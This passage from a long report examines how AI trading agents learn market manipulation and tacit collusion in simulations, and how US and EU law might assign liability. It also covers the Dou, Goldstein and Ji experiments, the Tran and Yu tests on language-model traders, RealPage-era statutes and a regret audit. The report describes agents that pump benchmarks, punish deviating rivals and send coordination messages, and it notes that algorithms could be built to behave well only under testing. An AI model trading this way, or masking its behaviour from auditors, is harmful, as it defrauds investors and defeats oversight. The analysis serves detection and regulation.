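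Their model separates two kinds of price impact. Buying v shares permanently raises the market price by

θv^δ

and selling v shares lowers it by the same amount. The buyer also pays a temporary premium of κv per share, which does not affect later prices. They set δ to 0.1, so an order ten times as large moves the price only about 1.26 times as far. Many small purchases can therefore raise a price much further than one large sale lowers it.

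Suppose a trader buys a tenth of a share ten times and then sells the whole share at once. We measure money in units of θ and use the study's setting of κ = 3θ.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Rise in the market price from the ten purchases | 7.9 |
| Paid above the starting price for the purchases | 3.6 |
| Received above the starting price for the sale | 7.9 |
| Temporary costs | 3.3 |
| Profit | About 1.1 |

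The sale then lowers the market price by 1, leaving it 6.9 above where it began. If the permanent impact were proportional to the size of each order (δ = 1), the same trades would lose about 2.8.

Tsaknaki and colleagues tested whether an agent could find such a strategy without the formula by training one on 500 simulated round trips of 21 steps each. The agent observed only the time, its holdings and the price. They compared it with a trader who knew the form of the equations but had to estimate θ, δ and κ from either 500 or 5,000 simulated trades. The table gives the average profit in 1,000 test runs, in ten-thousandths of a currency unit.

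| Method | Low volatility | Medium volatility | High volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning agent | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| Equations estimated from 500 trades | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |
| Equations estimated from 5,000 trades | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |
| Exact equations, limited to two trading speeds | 13 | 14 | 32 |

The agent outperformed the estimated equations at medium volatility, even when the estimates used ten times as much data. At high volatility, a setting based on Microsoft shares in 2018, no method produced a profit distinguishable from luck. If the agent's average profit of 11 is right, a tester would need roughly 6,000 runs to distinguish it from zero. A firm that tested an agent honestly but looked only at its profits could therefore miss the manipulation.

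The study is weaker evidence that the agent discovered manipulation by pursuing profit. At each step its training reward was the price multiplied by the number of shares bought, minus the temporary cost, so money spent on shares counted as a gain. The agent learned to buy for 20 steps, and then the simulation's rules forced it to sell everything. An agent that is rewarded for buying and then forced to sell will produce this pattern whether or not it has learned anything about price impact. Tsaknaki and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of trading follows from the reward, and that reversing the sign makes the agent sell first. The agent also learned to send smaller orders, which the strategy needs to be profitable, but this may be partly because its random exploration faded.

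The formula also gives lawyers a good example. A developer could put a plus sign in it where a minus sign belonged and deploy an agent that pumped up a price and sold at the top, although neither the developer nor the firm wanted this.

### Whose state of mind counts

Suppose a firm deploys the benchmark agent in a US futures market without foreseeing what it will do. Nobody at the firm would have the specific intent that Rule 180.2 requires. A regulator would have a better chance under the fraud-based Rule 180.1, where recklessness is enough, but would still have to show that the trades deceived someone and that some person was reckless.

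The developer is the first candidate. A developer who designs an agent to manipulate is in much the same position as Coscia, but prosecutors have struggled even with programmers who wrote their software by hand. In 2018 the Justice Department charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had built a tool for Navinder Sarao, a futures trader who admitted spoofing. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped them. The case against the developer of a general-purpose trading agent would be weaker still, because he might not know which markets his customers trade or what positions they hold.

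The firm is easier to hold liable. Under the Commodity Exchange Act, a company is liable for the acts of any "agent, or other person" working for it within the scope of the job. Congress wrote this rule about people, and a court might decide that software is a tool the firm uses rather than its agent. The orders would then be the firm's own, but a regulator would still need to attribute an employee's intent or recklessness to the firm.

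An individual supervisor may be responsible for failing to prevent someone else's violation. Under the securities laws, the SEC can punish a failure to supervise only when "another person" under the supervisor's control breaks the law. If only software placed the orders and no employee had a guilty state of mind, there may be no such person. CFTC Regulation 166.3 avoids this problem by treating poor supervision as a violation in itself, but it applies only to firms and individuals registered with the CFTC.

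No US court appears to have decided whether a firm is liable for manipulation that a trained agent found by itself. In *Coscia*, the software followed canceling rules that Coscia had requested, so the opinion does not settle the question. The nearest precedent is a contract dispute from Singapore, *B2C2 v. Quoine*. In 2017, after a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, B2C2's program sold ether for about 250 times its market price. Quoine reversed the trades, arguing that the buyers had made a mistake and that B2C2 knew it. The trial judge asked whether the programmer had that knowledge when he wrote the software, because the program did only what he told it to. Singapore's Court of Appeal kept this approach in 2020.

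The trial judge left open how the law should treat artificial intelligence that might be said to have a mind of its own. Under his method, a court would find no guilty mind behind the benchmark agent, because its developer did not choose the trading strategy and might not have anticipated it.

### Ways to close the gap

The smallest change would be to apply the recklessness standard to the design and testing of an agent. If a developer saw the agent raising a benchmark in simulation and deployed it anyway, a court could find him reckless without deciding what the software intended. The published experiments help a regulator because a developer can no longer easily call the danger unforeseeable if he includes a benchmark-linked position in the reward and lets the agent trade the security behind the benchmark. But the standard still favors a firm that avoids testing its agent, because the developer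 can't be accused of ignoring warnings from tests he never ran.

Negligence removes that advantage by asking what a careful developer would have done. American judges sometimes express this as a formula from a 1947 case about a barge. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the chance of harm without it and L is the size of the harm. Suppose a $200,000 test would reliably reveal that an agent manipulates a benchmark, the chance that the agent does so is 5%, and the holders of linked contracts would lose $10 million. The expected harm is $500,000, so a firm that skipped the test would be negligent.

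The figures would be hard to establish, since P is the chance that a new kind of system learns something its developer has not imagined. A court would also decide after the harm had happened, when the danger looked more obvious. US regulators could not adopt a negligence standard under section 10(b) unless Congress changed the law, because the Supreme Court held in 1976 and 1980 that the section requires scienter.

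A duty to supervise is easier to enforce because it concerns the firm's controls. The SEC already requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders before they reach the market. In August 2012, faulty software at the brokerage Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC charged Knight with inadequate controls, which did not require proof that anyone had meant to send the orders, and the firm paid $12 million to settle. However, a firm may treat the duty as paperwork, and a stream of ordinary orders that slowly raises a benchmark would get past controls designed to stop orders of absurd size.

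Under strict liability, a firm would pay for any manipulation by its agent, however careful the firm had been. It would therefore have a reason to consider how much to use the agent, as well as how thoroughly to test it. A careful firm might keep the agent out of thin markets, a choice that a court would rarely examine in a negligence case. But honest firms would pay for accidents they could not reasonably have prevented, and some would stop making useful trades. Strict liability also does not define manipulation. If the definition included any trade that moved a price, the pension fund would be liable for its 600 shares. The law professor Yesha Yadav argued in 2016 that intent, negligence and strict liability all fit algorithmic trading badly.

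Attributing intent to the software would preserve more of the existing law. Under the formal definition by Ward and colleagues, the benchmark agent would intend to raise the benchmark if it would stop overpaying once it was guaranteed the higher figure. A court could then treat that intent as the firm's, much as it does with an employee's. An honest trader with a large price impact would remain protected. But the regulator would need the version of the agent that sent the orders and a simulator that both sides accepted. The purpose may also be spread over several systems. In Byrd's social media experiment, a court that examined the trading policy and the language model separately might find no intent to mislead in either.

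The remaining proposal would define manipulation by its effect on the market. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime* lists this first among its suggested reforms, recommending that legislators replace the scienter-based assessment with a new definition and test. European law already defines manipulation partly by its effect.

### Article 12 of the EU Market Abuse Regulation

Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, defines manipulation for shares, derivatives and other financial instruments. Its first test covers any trade, order or other behavior that

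- gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or
- secures, or is likely to secure, a price at an "abnormal or artificial level".

Neither part mentions the trader's intent. The person responsible has a defense if he can show that he had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. This defense is narrow because regulators have formally accepted very few practices, mainly arrangements in which a broker supports trading in a company's shares. Most honest traders are protected instead because their trades don't meet the definition. The pension fund's purchase, for example, moved the price but correctly signaled that someone wanted 600 shares.

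Other parts of the article do depend on knowledge. Someone who spreads false information, or supplies false figures for a benchmark, commits manipulation if he knew or ought to have known that the information was false. But the benchmark clause also covers any other behavior that manipulates the benchmark's calculation, without repeating the reference to knowledge. That wording fits the simulated agent well, because the agent distorted the average through real trades at prices it would otherwise have refused. The article also names algorithmic and high-frequency trading among the ways orders can have a forbidden effect.

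The practical difference from US law is large for a firm whose agent overpaid to raise a benchmark, because a European regulator could impose a civil penalty without finding an employee who had planned it. National law must allow maximum fines for companies of at least €15 million or 15% of annual turnover. MiFID II, a separate EU directive, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have controls that prevent their systems from being used for market abuse. Regulators can enforce this requirement before the agent trades.

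The definition still leaves several problems. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime* points out that prosecutors usually have to prove scienter, or another mental state, before misconduct counts as a crime. The EU's directive on criminal penalties likewise requires member states to punish serious manipulation when someone commits it intentionally. The most severe penalties, including prison, therefore still depend on human intent.

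The paper adds that self-learning, opaque systems make it harder to decide who is liable. Article 12 can apply to people who take part in a company's decision to trade, but it does not specify how to treat a manager who approved an agent but did not approve any of its orders. Detection is also difficult because EU markets are fragmented and cross national borders. An agent might buy shares in Paris to move the price of a derivative in Frankfurt, so each venue would have only part of the evidence.

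The words "abnormal or artificial" raise the question disputed in *Wilson* of what the right price is. Under European law the regulator does not have to prove intent, but must still explain why one price is artificial and another merely high. Azzutti and colleagues also warn that agents might tacitly collude, which need not involve any false signal. The regulator would then have to argue that a stable price is abnormal even though every agent in the market willingly quotes it.

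### Where US regulators stand

In the United States, the CFTC has started with the more basic problem of identifying who is behind an agent. In September 2026 it announced a series of public roundtables on new financial technologies. The first, on October 28, included a session on whether and how its rules might apply when autonomous agents trade for others. EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026) describes the agenda as a list of topics without proposals.

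The Commission's chairman, Michael Selig, gave the example of a refrigerator that earns rewards from a holding of the cryptocurrency ether and spends them on groceries. He asked whether the developer would have to register, who would be responsible for the agent's actions and how a regulator could identify the customer, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026). He said the current framework assumes regulators can identify each participant and its role. Selig also warned that agents built on similar models might trade in similar ways, and that their speed could make surveillance harder. But he said agents might also give small traders and businesses risk management tools that only institutions can afford today.

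Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that Selig promised an approach mindful of the risks and asked the industry for advice. None of this changes the state of mind the CFTC must prove. A developer who wants to know today whether an unplanned manipulation would violate Rule 180.1 has to rely on the existing definition of recklessness, which the Commission wrote with human traders in mind.

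### Which definitions a developer could train on

A legal standard can guide training only if it describes conduct that the developer can measure in a simulator. Negligence and the duty to supervise describe what the developer and the firm should do, so they are reasons to run a test rather than instructions for the agent. Strict liability can suggest how heavy a penalty should be, but not which conduct to penalize. The standards that translate best are the but-for test, applied as the reward comparison from *Phillips*, and a definition by effect.

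For the benchmark agent, the comparison objective is

M + ψβ(0)

where β(0) is the benchmark in the same simulated session without the agent's orders. The agent cannot change β(0), so it can increase its reward only by improving M, its ordinary trading gains. In the earlier example, the buyer who overpaid by 100 to gain 200 would now lose 100, and would stop. An honest agent that moved the benchmark while trading for other reasons would lose only the extra reward from its linked position.

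This objective does nothing about the round trips that Tsaknaki and colleagues studied, because ψ is zero for them. The developer could instead compare the actual price of each trade with the price the market would have had without the agent, then charge purchases at the higher of the two and credit sales at the lower. In the ten-purchase example, the agent's sales would be credited at the starting price, turning its profit of 1.1 into a loss of 3.9. The rule is too strict for a trader with real information that nobody else would have discovered, because the trader would get no credit for the price correction those purchases caused.

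An effect-based penalty would be based on the price change itself, whatever the agent holds. It would catch the round trip, which leaves the price 6.9 higher although the agent has bought nothing overall. It would also penalize the pension fund, whose purchase was meant to last and gave an honest signal of demand. A developer could reduce that problem by penalizing only the price change that remains when the agent's net purchases are zero. The developer could also average that change over many sessions, because an honest market maker should move the price up about as often as down. This version would miss an agent that kept the shares it had bought to raise a benchmark, so a developer would need to combine it with the comparison objective.

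All of these calculations need a market without the agent's orders, which only a simulator can provide. In a simpler test that needs no such market, the developer runs the agent in the same simulated sessions with linked positions of +40, 0 and −40 and compares the average benchmark. With a position of +40, an agent that is hedging will tend to sell the security, which lowers the benchmark and hurts its linked position, while a manipulator will tend to buy, which raises the benchmark. If the benchmark moves in the agent's favor each time the developer reverses the position, the developer has evidence of manipulation before the agent trades in a real market. If the agent can't observe its linked position, the developer has to train a separate agent for each position.

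## Trading agents that learned to collude: the Dou, Goldstein and Ji experiments

In the Michigan simulations, an agent raised a benchmark by trading too aggressively, but agents can also distort a price by trading too little. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated agents that knew what an asset was worth and could not communicate with each other. The agents learned to hold back their orders, which kept the price further from the true value and gave them supra-competitive profits (more than they would earn in competition). They sent no false signals, and nobody had planned the result. In some simulated markets, each agent held back because trading harder would have set off a costly response, while in others the agents held back because they had all learned the same mistake.

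### What two traders gain by holding back

Suppose two traders both learn that an asset is worth $2.40 more than its current price, and that the price rises by one cent for every share they buy. Write v for the $2.40 and λ for the one cent. If the first trader buys x₁ shares and the second buys x₂, the first trader's profit is

x₁(v − λx₁ − λx₂)

If one trader orders x₂ shares, the other's best order is (v − λx₂)/2λ. When both traders choose their best order, each buys v/3λ, or 80 shares. A single trader in their place would buy v/2λ, or 120 shares, so the two earn the most together by buying 60 each.

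| Situation | Shares bought | Price rise | Profit | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 80 each | $1.60 | $64 each | v²/9λ |
| Both hold back | 60 each | $1.20 | $72 each | v²/8λ |
| One holds back, the other does not | 60 and 90 | $1.50 | $54 and $81 | 9v²/64λ for the larger buyer |

Each trader earns $8 more when both hold back than when they compete, but either can earn a further $9 by buying 90 shares while the other still buys 60. If they trade only once, both will be tempted to do this, and neither will hold back.

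If they trade repeatedly, a threat can hold it in place. Suppose that after any such deviation the other trader competes in every later round. The deviator gains $9 once and then loses $8 a round. If a dollar in the next round is worth γ dollars now, the threat works when

8γ/(1 − γ) > 9

which requires γ to be above about 0.53. Traders who deal many times a day would easily meet this condition, provided that each can tell when the other has deviated.

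Restraint also makes the price less accurate. The price moves only halfway to the true value, compared with two-thirds of the way under competition.

### The simulated market

Dou and colleagues extended Kyle's model to repeated rounds with several informed traders. In each round the agents traded a new asset whose value varied around an average of 1. Two agents knew the exact value, while noise traders sent random orders. A third group, called information-insensitive investors, ignored news and bought when the price was below the asset's average value and sold when it was above. In the main setting they bought 500 more units for every 1 that the price fell. A market maker saw the combined order from the agents and the noise traders and set a price, weighing the cost of holding inventory against the error in the price. It re-estimated its pricing rule from the last 10,000 rounds.

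The agents used Q-learning, the method that also produced Byrd's spoofing agent. Each agent kept a table of Q estimates for 15 order sizes in each situation. A situation consisted of the asset's value now, its value in the last round and the last price. After every round the agent updated one entry:

new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × [π + γ × max Q(s′, x′)]

Here s is the situation, x is the order the agent sent, and π is the profit from the round. The last term is the highest estimate for any order x′ in the next situation, s′. The learning rate α was 0.01, so each new result had a weight of 1%, and γ was 0.95. The agents, which never saw each other's orders, began by sending random orders and gradually shifted to those with the highest estimates.

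Dou and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and stopped only when no agent had changed its strategy for a million rounds. This took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. They measured the result by

Δ = (π − π_N)/(π_M − π_N)

where π is the agents' average profit, π_N the profit from competition and π_M the profit of a perfect cartel. In the two-trader example, if each trader bought 70 shares, each would earn $70 and Δ would be 0.75.

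The example's formulas fit the simulated market well. With 500 units of demand for each unit of price, λ is about 1/500, and the formulas predict that each agent will earn about 49 a round under competition and 55 in a cartel. The agents earned about 54 each. A perfect cartel could have earned only about an eighth more than competing agents, and the agents achieved most of that gain.

### Restraint enforced by punishment

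When there was little noise, Δ averaged about 0.75 and the agents followed what economists call a price-trigger strategy. They traded cautiously as long as the last price was near the level that cautious trading would produce. If the price had moved much further, both traded aggressively in the next round, which cut both their profits, and then returned to cautious trading over a round or two.

Dou and colleagues tested this by interfering with agents that had finished learning. They forced one agent to trade more aggressively for a single round. It earned more in that round at the other's expense, but in the next round both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. They also added unexpected noise orders of different sizes. An order equal to 0.25% of an agent's typical order produced no response. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% produced roughly the same burst of trading, which is the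 pattern a threshold rule would produce. The agents reacted to the price, so an outsider's order could trigger a punishment as easily as a rival's order could.

The most convincing test was to retrain the agents without the last price as an input. They could no longer detect whether anyone had deviated, so they competed, and Δ fell to zero.

Dou and colleagues explain how punishment emerges in stages, although the learning rule has no term for punishment or for a rival. While the agents are still choosing at random, aggressive orders earn more on average, so both learn to trade aggressively in every situation. As the random choices fade, the agents compete, and each learns that the situation following a large price move is worth little. The estimate for an aggressive order in a calm market includes the value of the situation it leads to, so that estimate falls too. Eventually it drops below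 the estimate for a cautious order, which has hardly changed since the early rounds. Both agents then switch to cautious orders in calm markets, earn more and stay there. They still punish a large price move with aggressive orders because those orders kept the highest estimate in that situation from the period when the agents competed.

### Restraint from a shared learning mistake

With a thousand times as much noise, the agents again earned about 54 a round. But when the researchers forced one agent to trade more aggressively, that agent earned more and the other did not react.

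These agents held back because of what Dou and colleagues call over-pruning bias. Suppose an agent estimates that a large order is worth 100 and a small one 98, and ignore later rounds. If noise then makes the large order lose 400, the agent's estimate for it falls to 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 400 = 95. The agent switches to the small order and, because it no longer sends the large one, gets no new results to correct the estimate. If noise had instead made the large order earn 600, the estimate would have risen to 105. The agent would have kept using the large order, and ordinary results would soon have brought the estimate back towards 100. Only bad luck therefore has a lasting effect. Noise moves the price for every share in an order, so large orders suffer the worst losses and the agent is most likely to abandon them.

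| | Punishment | Shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | Little noise and many information-insensitive investors | Much noise, or few such investors |
| Response to a forced deviation | Both agents trade aggressively in the next round | None |
| Effect of more noise | Lower Δ | Higher Δ |
| Effect of giving future profits more weight | Higher Δ | Almost none |
| Who loses to the agents | Information-insensitive investors, about 108 a round | The same investors, about 88, and noise traders, about 20 |

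When information-insensitive investors dominate, the price closely follows the agents' total order, so a deviation is visible. When there are few of them, the market maker tries to work out the asset's value from the orders it receives. Informed traders must then keep their orders small enough to hide in the noise, and it is hard to tell from the price what any of them did. Dou and colleagues proved that price-trigger collusion is impossible in such a market, even between perfectly rational traders.

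Punishment also occurs reliably only when there is very little noise. In the main setting, it was the usual outcome only when the typical noise order was below about 3 units, while the two agents together typically traded around 200. Few real markets have so little uninformed trading. The shared mistake does not need such special conditions, so it is more plausible than punishment outside a simulator, although trading firms may use better learning methods than these agents did. Dou and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept.

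A firm has a reason to fix the mistake in its own agent. In the noisy market, when both agents used a learning rate of 0.1, each reached a Δ of about 0.8. When one used 0.001 instead, which averages out bad luck over many more rounds, its Δ rose to about 1.2 and the other's fell to about 0.1. But when both used 0.001, each reached only about 0.2. Firms therefore face the same dilemma in choosing an algorithm as in choosing an order. Dou and colleagues let agents choose their own learning rates and found that both could settle on the higher, cruder rates.

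### Effects on prices and liquidity

Dou and colleagues measured price informativeness by comparing the variance of the agents' orders with the variance of the noise. They measured liquidity by how little the market maker's position changes when a noise order arrives. Both kinds of collusion reduced informativeness and liquidity and increased mispricing, the gap between the expected price and the true value. Increasing the number of informed agents, up to nine, improved all three measures relative to the cartel benchmark. In the low-noise market, agents that gave more weight to future profits colluded more and made prices worse.

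In the two-trader example with a Δ of 0.75, each trader buys 70 shares instead of 80. The variance of their orders falls by about 23%, and the price moves 58% of the way to the true value instead of 67%. The loss to each investor is small and would be hard to notice from prices alone, but it recurs in every round.

### Can agents collude without an agreement?

In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), a column for Bloomberg Law, Aaron Brown objects to Dou and colleagues' use of the word "collude". He argues that colluding means having a secret agreement, with a suggestion of wrongdoing. By his count, they use variants of the word 322 times, yet their abstract says that the agents collude without "agreement, communication, or intent". Brown asks how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent.

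Dou and colleagues define collusion as behavior in which the agents together earn more than they would in competition, and each could make a short-term gain by deviating at the others' expense. Economists can define the word as they like, so the charge of contradiction fails, but meeting the definition doesn't show that anyone did anything wrong. Kyle's lone informed trader also trades less aggressively, and legally, to limit his effect on the price.

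A better reply relies on the punishment. In the low-noise market, each agent's restraint depended on how the other would respond, and it disappeared when the agents could no longer observe the price. This conditional restraint is what makes a cartel profitable. A written agreement between traders would add little, since a court would not enforce it, and other investors would lose the same amount with or without it.

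The reply fails for the noisy market, where neither agent's restraint depends on the other's response and either could profit by trading more. These agents meet the behavioral definition only because they have not discovered that they could do better. Calling this collusion is misleading and could lead a regulator to look for a threat that does not exist. Brown's objection is strong here, even though the investors' losses are just as real.

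### Agents that sell the same asset

Later experiments often report high profits without establishing what sustains them. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) studies two agents that each have to sell 100 units within ten periods. Every sale lowers the price for both. Agents that cooperate each sell 10 units per period, while agents that compete each try to sell before the other has pushed the price down. By the study's formulas, each competing agent sells about 19 units in the first period and 4 in the last. Competition raises each agent's total cost from 13 to about 13.7.

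Agents that had to commit to a full schedule in advance learned to compete. Agents that could see the current price, but not earlier ones, also stayed close to the competitive result. Agents that remembered prices and their own trades beat that result much more often. An agent would need memory to punish a rival, but this experiment did not test for punishment.

It also showed that profits are unreliable evidence of collusion. In a variant where each agent's immediate price impact depended only on its own order, agents with fixed schedules appeared to beat the competitive benchmark. They could not have been responding to each other, because they chose every trade before the session began. They appeared to beat it because they had settled on the original market's competitive schedule, and that schedule happened to cost less to trade in the variant.

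In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (October 2026), the same researchers tested directly for punishment. They trained ten pairs of agents with memory, and all ten beat the competitive benchmark. They then trained a new agent against the pairs' average schedule to find a profitable deviation, and forced one member of each pair to make the new agent's first trade. The other member responded by selling faster over the next four periods, while the deviator still had most of its units to sell. In every pair, this cost the deviator more than it had gained.

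Selling faster after an unexpected fall in price could be ordinary self-protection. To check, Koulouris and Campajola sampled thousands of similar schedules and found some that would have earned the responding agent more while hurting the deviator less. The responding agent's actual choice was therefore not simply the most profitable one available. The result is good evidence of punishment, but only for one deviation in the first period, between two agents, in a market with almost no random price movement. Dou and colleagues also found punishment under that market condition, and the agents here were much more sophisticated than Q-learners.

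### A market maker and a trader who both own the asset

*The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) models a market maker and a trader on opposite sides of the market. The market maker chooses how far each purchase raises the price and each sale lowers it, and the trader chooses how much to buy or sell. Both count their wealth as cash plus the market value of their holdings. If one holds 600 shares and the other 400, a one-dollar rise makes them $600 and $400 richer on paper, so they share an interest in a higher price.

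Suppose purchases and sales are equally likely, and the market maker raises the price by 2% for each purchase but lowers it by only 1% for each sale. Apart from news, the price then tends to rise by about 0.5% a round and is typically more than 60% too high after 100 rounds. Foscari and colleagues proved that a common learning method, in which each agent repeatedly adjusts its strategy in the direction that increases its expected wealth, leads to persistent overpricing of this kind.

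The result holds even for agents that care only about the next round, so it cannot depend on the threat of punishment. Each agent acts on an incentive that they all share. The harm also differs in kind, because these agents push the price away from its fundamental value, whereas the informed traders let it approach that value too slowly. The reward comparison from *Phillips*, which values holdings on a price path without the agents' own trades, would remove the shared incentive.

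### What language-model traders learned

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for collusion by checking whether agents punish a rival that deviates. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to deviate for one period, and compared the other agent's next orders with those in the original. The original and the copy used the same random draws, so any systematic difference came from the deviation. They ran the test in a market based on Kyle's model, using Q-learners, small language models trained by reinforcement learning, and larger language models given only a prompt.

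In the table, an index of 0 means the agents traded as much as competitors would, and 1 means they traded as little as a cartel would. The response is the rival's extra trading, measured in units ordered per unit of the asset's value. When the researchers told a language model to punish, its response was 0.34.

| Traders | Index | Rival's response | Did deviating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners, ordinary noise | 0.86 | 0.00 | Yes |
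| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against copies of itself | 1.18 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival programmed to punish | 0.95 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Qwen3-8B, prompt only | −5.10 to 1.37, depending on the amount of noise | 0.00 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning, prompt only | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.02, within chance | No clear gain or loss |

This confirms that the Q-learners shared the same mistake. Tran and Yu then let the agents update their estimates for orders they had not sent, using what those orders would have earned. The index fell to −0.10, roughly the competitive level.

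They found less support for the other mechanism. In a low-noise market like the one where Dou and colleagues reported punishment, the Q-learners responded to a deviation, but so weakly that deviating was still profitable. Dou and colleagues' tests, by contrast, had suggested that small deviations were not worthwhile.

Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, reached cartel-level profits with a much simpler strategy. It learned to order exactly the number its prompt gave as the asset's value. In the market where it trained, that happened to be slightly less than a cartel would order. By Tran and Yu's formula, the same strategy would have an index of about −1.7 in a market with half as much noise, which means it would be far more aggressive than competitive trading. The model also traded the same way when it had no rival.

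Training against a punishing rival taught the model to avoid punishment but not to inflict it. Two copies of the resulting agent held back when trading with each other, although neither would have reacted if the other had stopped holding back. The researchers did produce enforcement in a separate price-setting game between two firms, where a model trained against a rival that often undercut it learned to match the cuts. In four of nine runs, copies of this model made a 10% price cut unprofitable for each other. Their prices and profits nearly matched those of copies that never responded, so the difference showed only when one copy was forced to cut its price.

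The models' messages were also a poor guide to their behavior. When Tran and Yu let Qwen3-8B traders exchange one message per period, about 80% of the messages proposed acting together, but no trader threatened another and none responded to a deviation. A monitor that read the messages would have reported a conspiracy, even though the messages had no effect on enforcement. These results do not rule out collusion by stronger systems, since the models that Tran and Yu trained had at most 4 billion parameters. A test of one-period deviations could also miss an agent that punishes only repeated deviations.

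### Restraint under the manipulation tests

Suppose regulators had complete records of the two traders who each buy 60 shares instead of 80. The traders want every order to fill, so they are not spoofing. They pay $1.20 above the starting price for shares worth $2.40 above it, so each order is profitable by itself and passes the criterion drawn from *Wilson*. Neither trader has a linked position, so the two objectives in the *Phillips* comparison are identical.

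Deception is no easier to find. The agents' orders show less demand than competing traders' orders would, but the law does not require informed traders to reveal what they know, or to trade at all. The punishment looks even more innocent because it consists of competitive trading. A detector that searched for bursts of aggressive trading would flag the agents only in the rounds when they brought the price closer to the true value.

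A regulator could argue under Rule 180.2 that the price is artificial because it leaves out demand that competition would have supplied. But a single informed trader would lawfully buy 120 shares and produce the same price. The two-trader case is objectionable because the traders would otherwise have been rivals. That is a matter for antitrust law, which usually requires an agreement. Under Rule 180.2, the regulator would also have to prove specific intent.

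A training penalty designed to prevent manipulation can make this problem worse. Suppose a developer charges each agent half of the cost that its own price impact adds to its order, or λx²/2. An agent whose rival buys 60 shares now maximizes

x(v − λx − 60λ) − λx²/2

With the earlier figures, the best order for an agent penalized for its price impact is also 60 shares. The penalty makes two competing agents trade exactly as a cartel would, even though neither punishes the other or has made a learning mistake. A developer who penalizes price impact should therefore also check whether the agents trade less than unpenalized competitors would.

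The right correction depends on what causes the restraint. Removing past prices from the agents' inputs ended the punishment in Dou and colleagues' market, but it would also disable honest strategies that rely on price history. It would not help agents that have wrongly learned to avoid large orders, which need a lower learning rate or, as in Tran and Yu's experiment, updates for the orders they did not send. A developer can tell which problem an agent has by forcing a deviation in a copy of the simulated market. Regulators cannot copy a live market, so they have to work from the actual orders and prices.

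## Testing for collusion without proof of agreement: the regret audit

Researchers at Northwestern University have proposed an audit that looks for collusion in a firm's own pricing records. The auditor calculates how much more the firm would have earned by systematically replacing the prices it chose with others. For a firm that competes, the gain is close to zero, because it has found roughly its best price. A firm that keeps its price high alongside a rival could usually earn more, at least briefly, by undercutting. The auditor doesn't need evidence of an agreement, which US antitrust law requires but learning agents rarely leave.

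### Why antitrust law requires an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Two gas station owners break it if they phone each other and settle on a price, but not if each merely watches the other's sign and keeps his own price high. Lawyers call the second case tacit collusion, and the US Supreme Court described it in 1993 as "not in itself unlawful".

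*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) gives two reasons for the courts' restraint. Judges find it hard to distinguish tacit collusion from independent decisions that take rivals into account, and they lack a remedy, since a court can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react. Courts can still infer an agreement from parallel prices plus other evidence that the firms did not act independently, such as a price rise right after a private meeting.

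Agents that learn separately may provide no such evidence. The agents in Dou and colleagues' experiments never communicated, and the owners of such agents need not know each other. Perkins Coie's *Algorithmic Price-Fixing* warns that current statutes and case law may not reach independent algorithms that learn to coordinate.

In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed that competition law ban pricing algorithms with certain collusive properties, whether or not anyone had agreed to use them. Regulators would look for these properties by reading the source code or running the algorithm on test inputs. Hartline and colleagues object that a neural network's code reveals little about its behavior, and that no set of tests can cover every market condition. A firm could also design an algorithm to behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines.

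### What the new pricing statutes changed

State legislatures have taken a narrower approach, prompted largely by RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. Renters sued, alleging that the software helped landlords collude. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court approved settlements in the main class action. By then, three states had passed laws on pricing algorithms and collusion.

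| State | Took effect | Markets covered | What the law forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | December 2025 | Rental housing | Knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that collects data from several landlords |
| California | January 2026 | All | Using a shared pricing algorithm in a conspiracy, or coercing others to adopt its prices |
| Connecticut | January 2026 | Rental housing | Setting rents with software that uses competitors' nonpublic data |

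California's law covers the most markets but does little to change the agreement requirement. *Business and Professions Code section 16729* forbids using a shared algorithm as part of a conspiracy, which was already unlawful. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Cartwright Act* (2025) says that the bill "clarifies" this point. The law's ban on coercion goes further, and the law also makes it easier to start a conspiracy case because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* notes that the law does not restrict firms' proprietary pricing tools.

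New York changed its law more. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) treats following the software's advice as an unlawful agreement in itself, so nobody has to prove that the landlords agreed to anything. But Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that a federal judge has temporarily blocked part of the law, finding RealPage "marginally" likely to show that it restricts protected speech. The state has asked the court to reconsider. Connecticut's ban does not mention an agreement.

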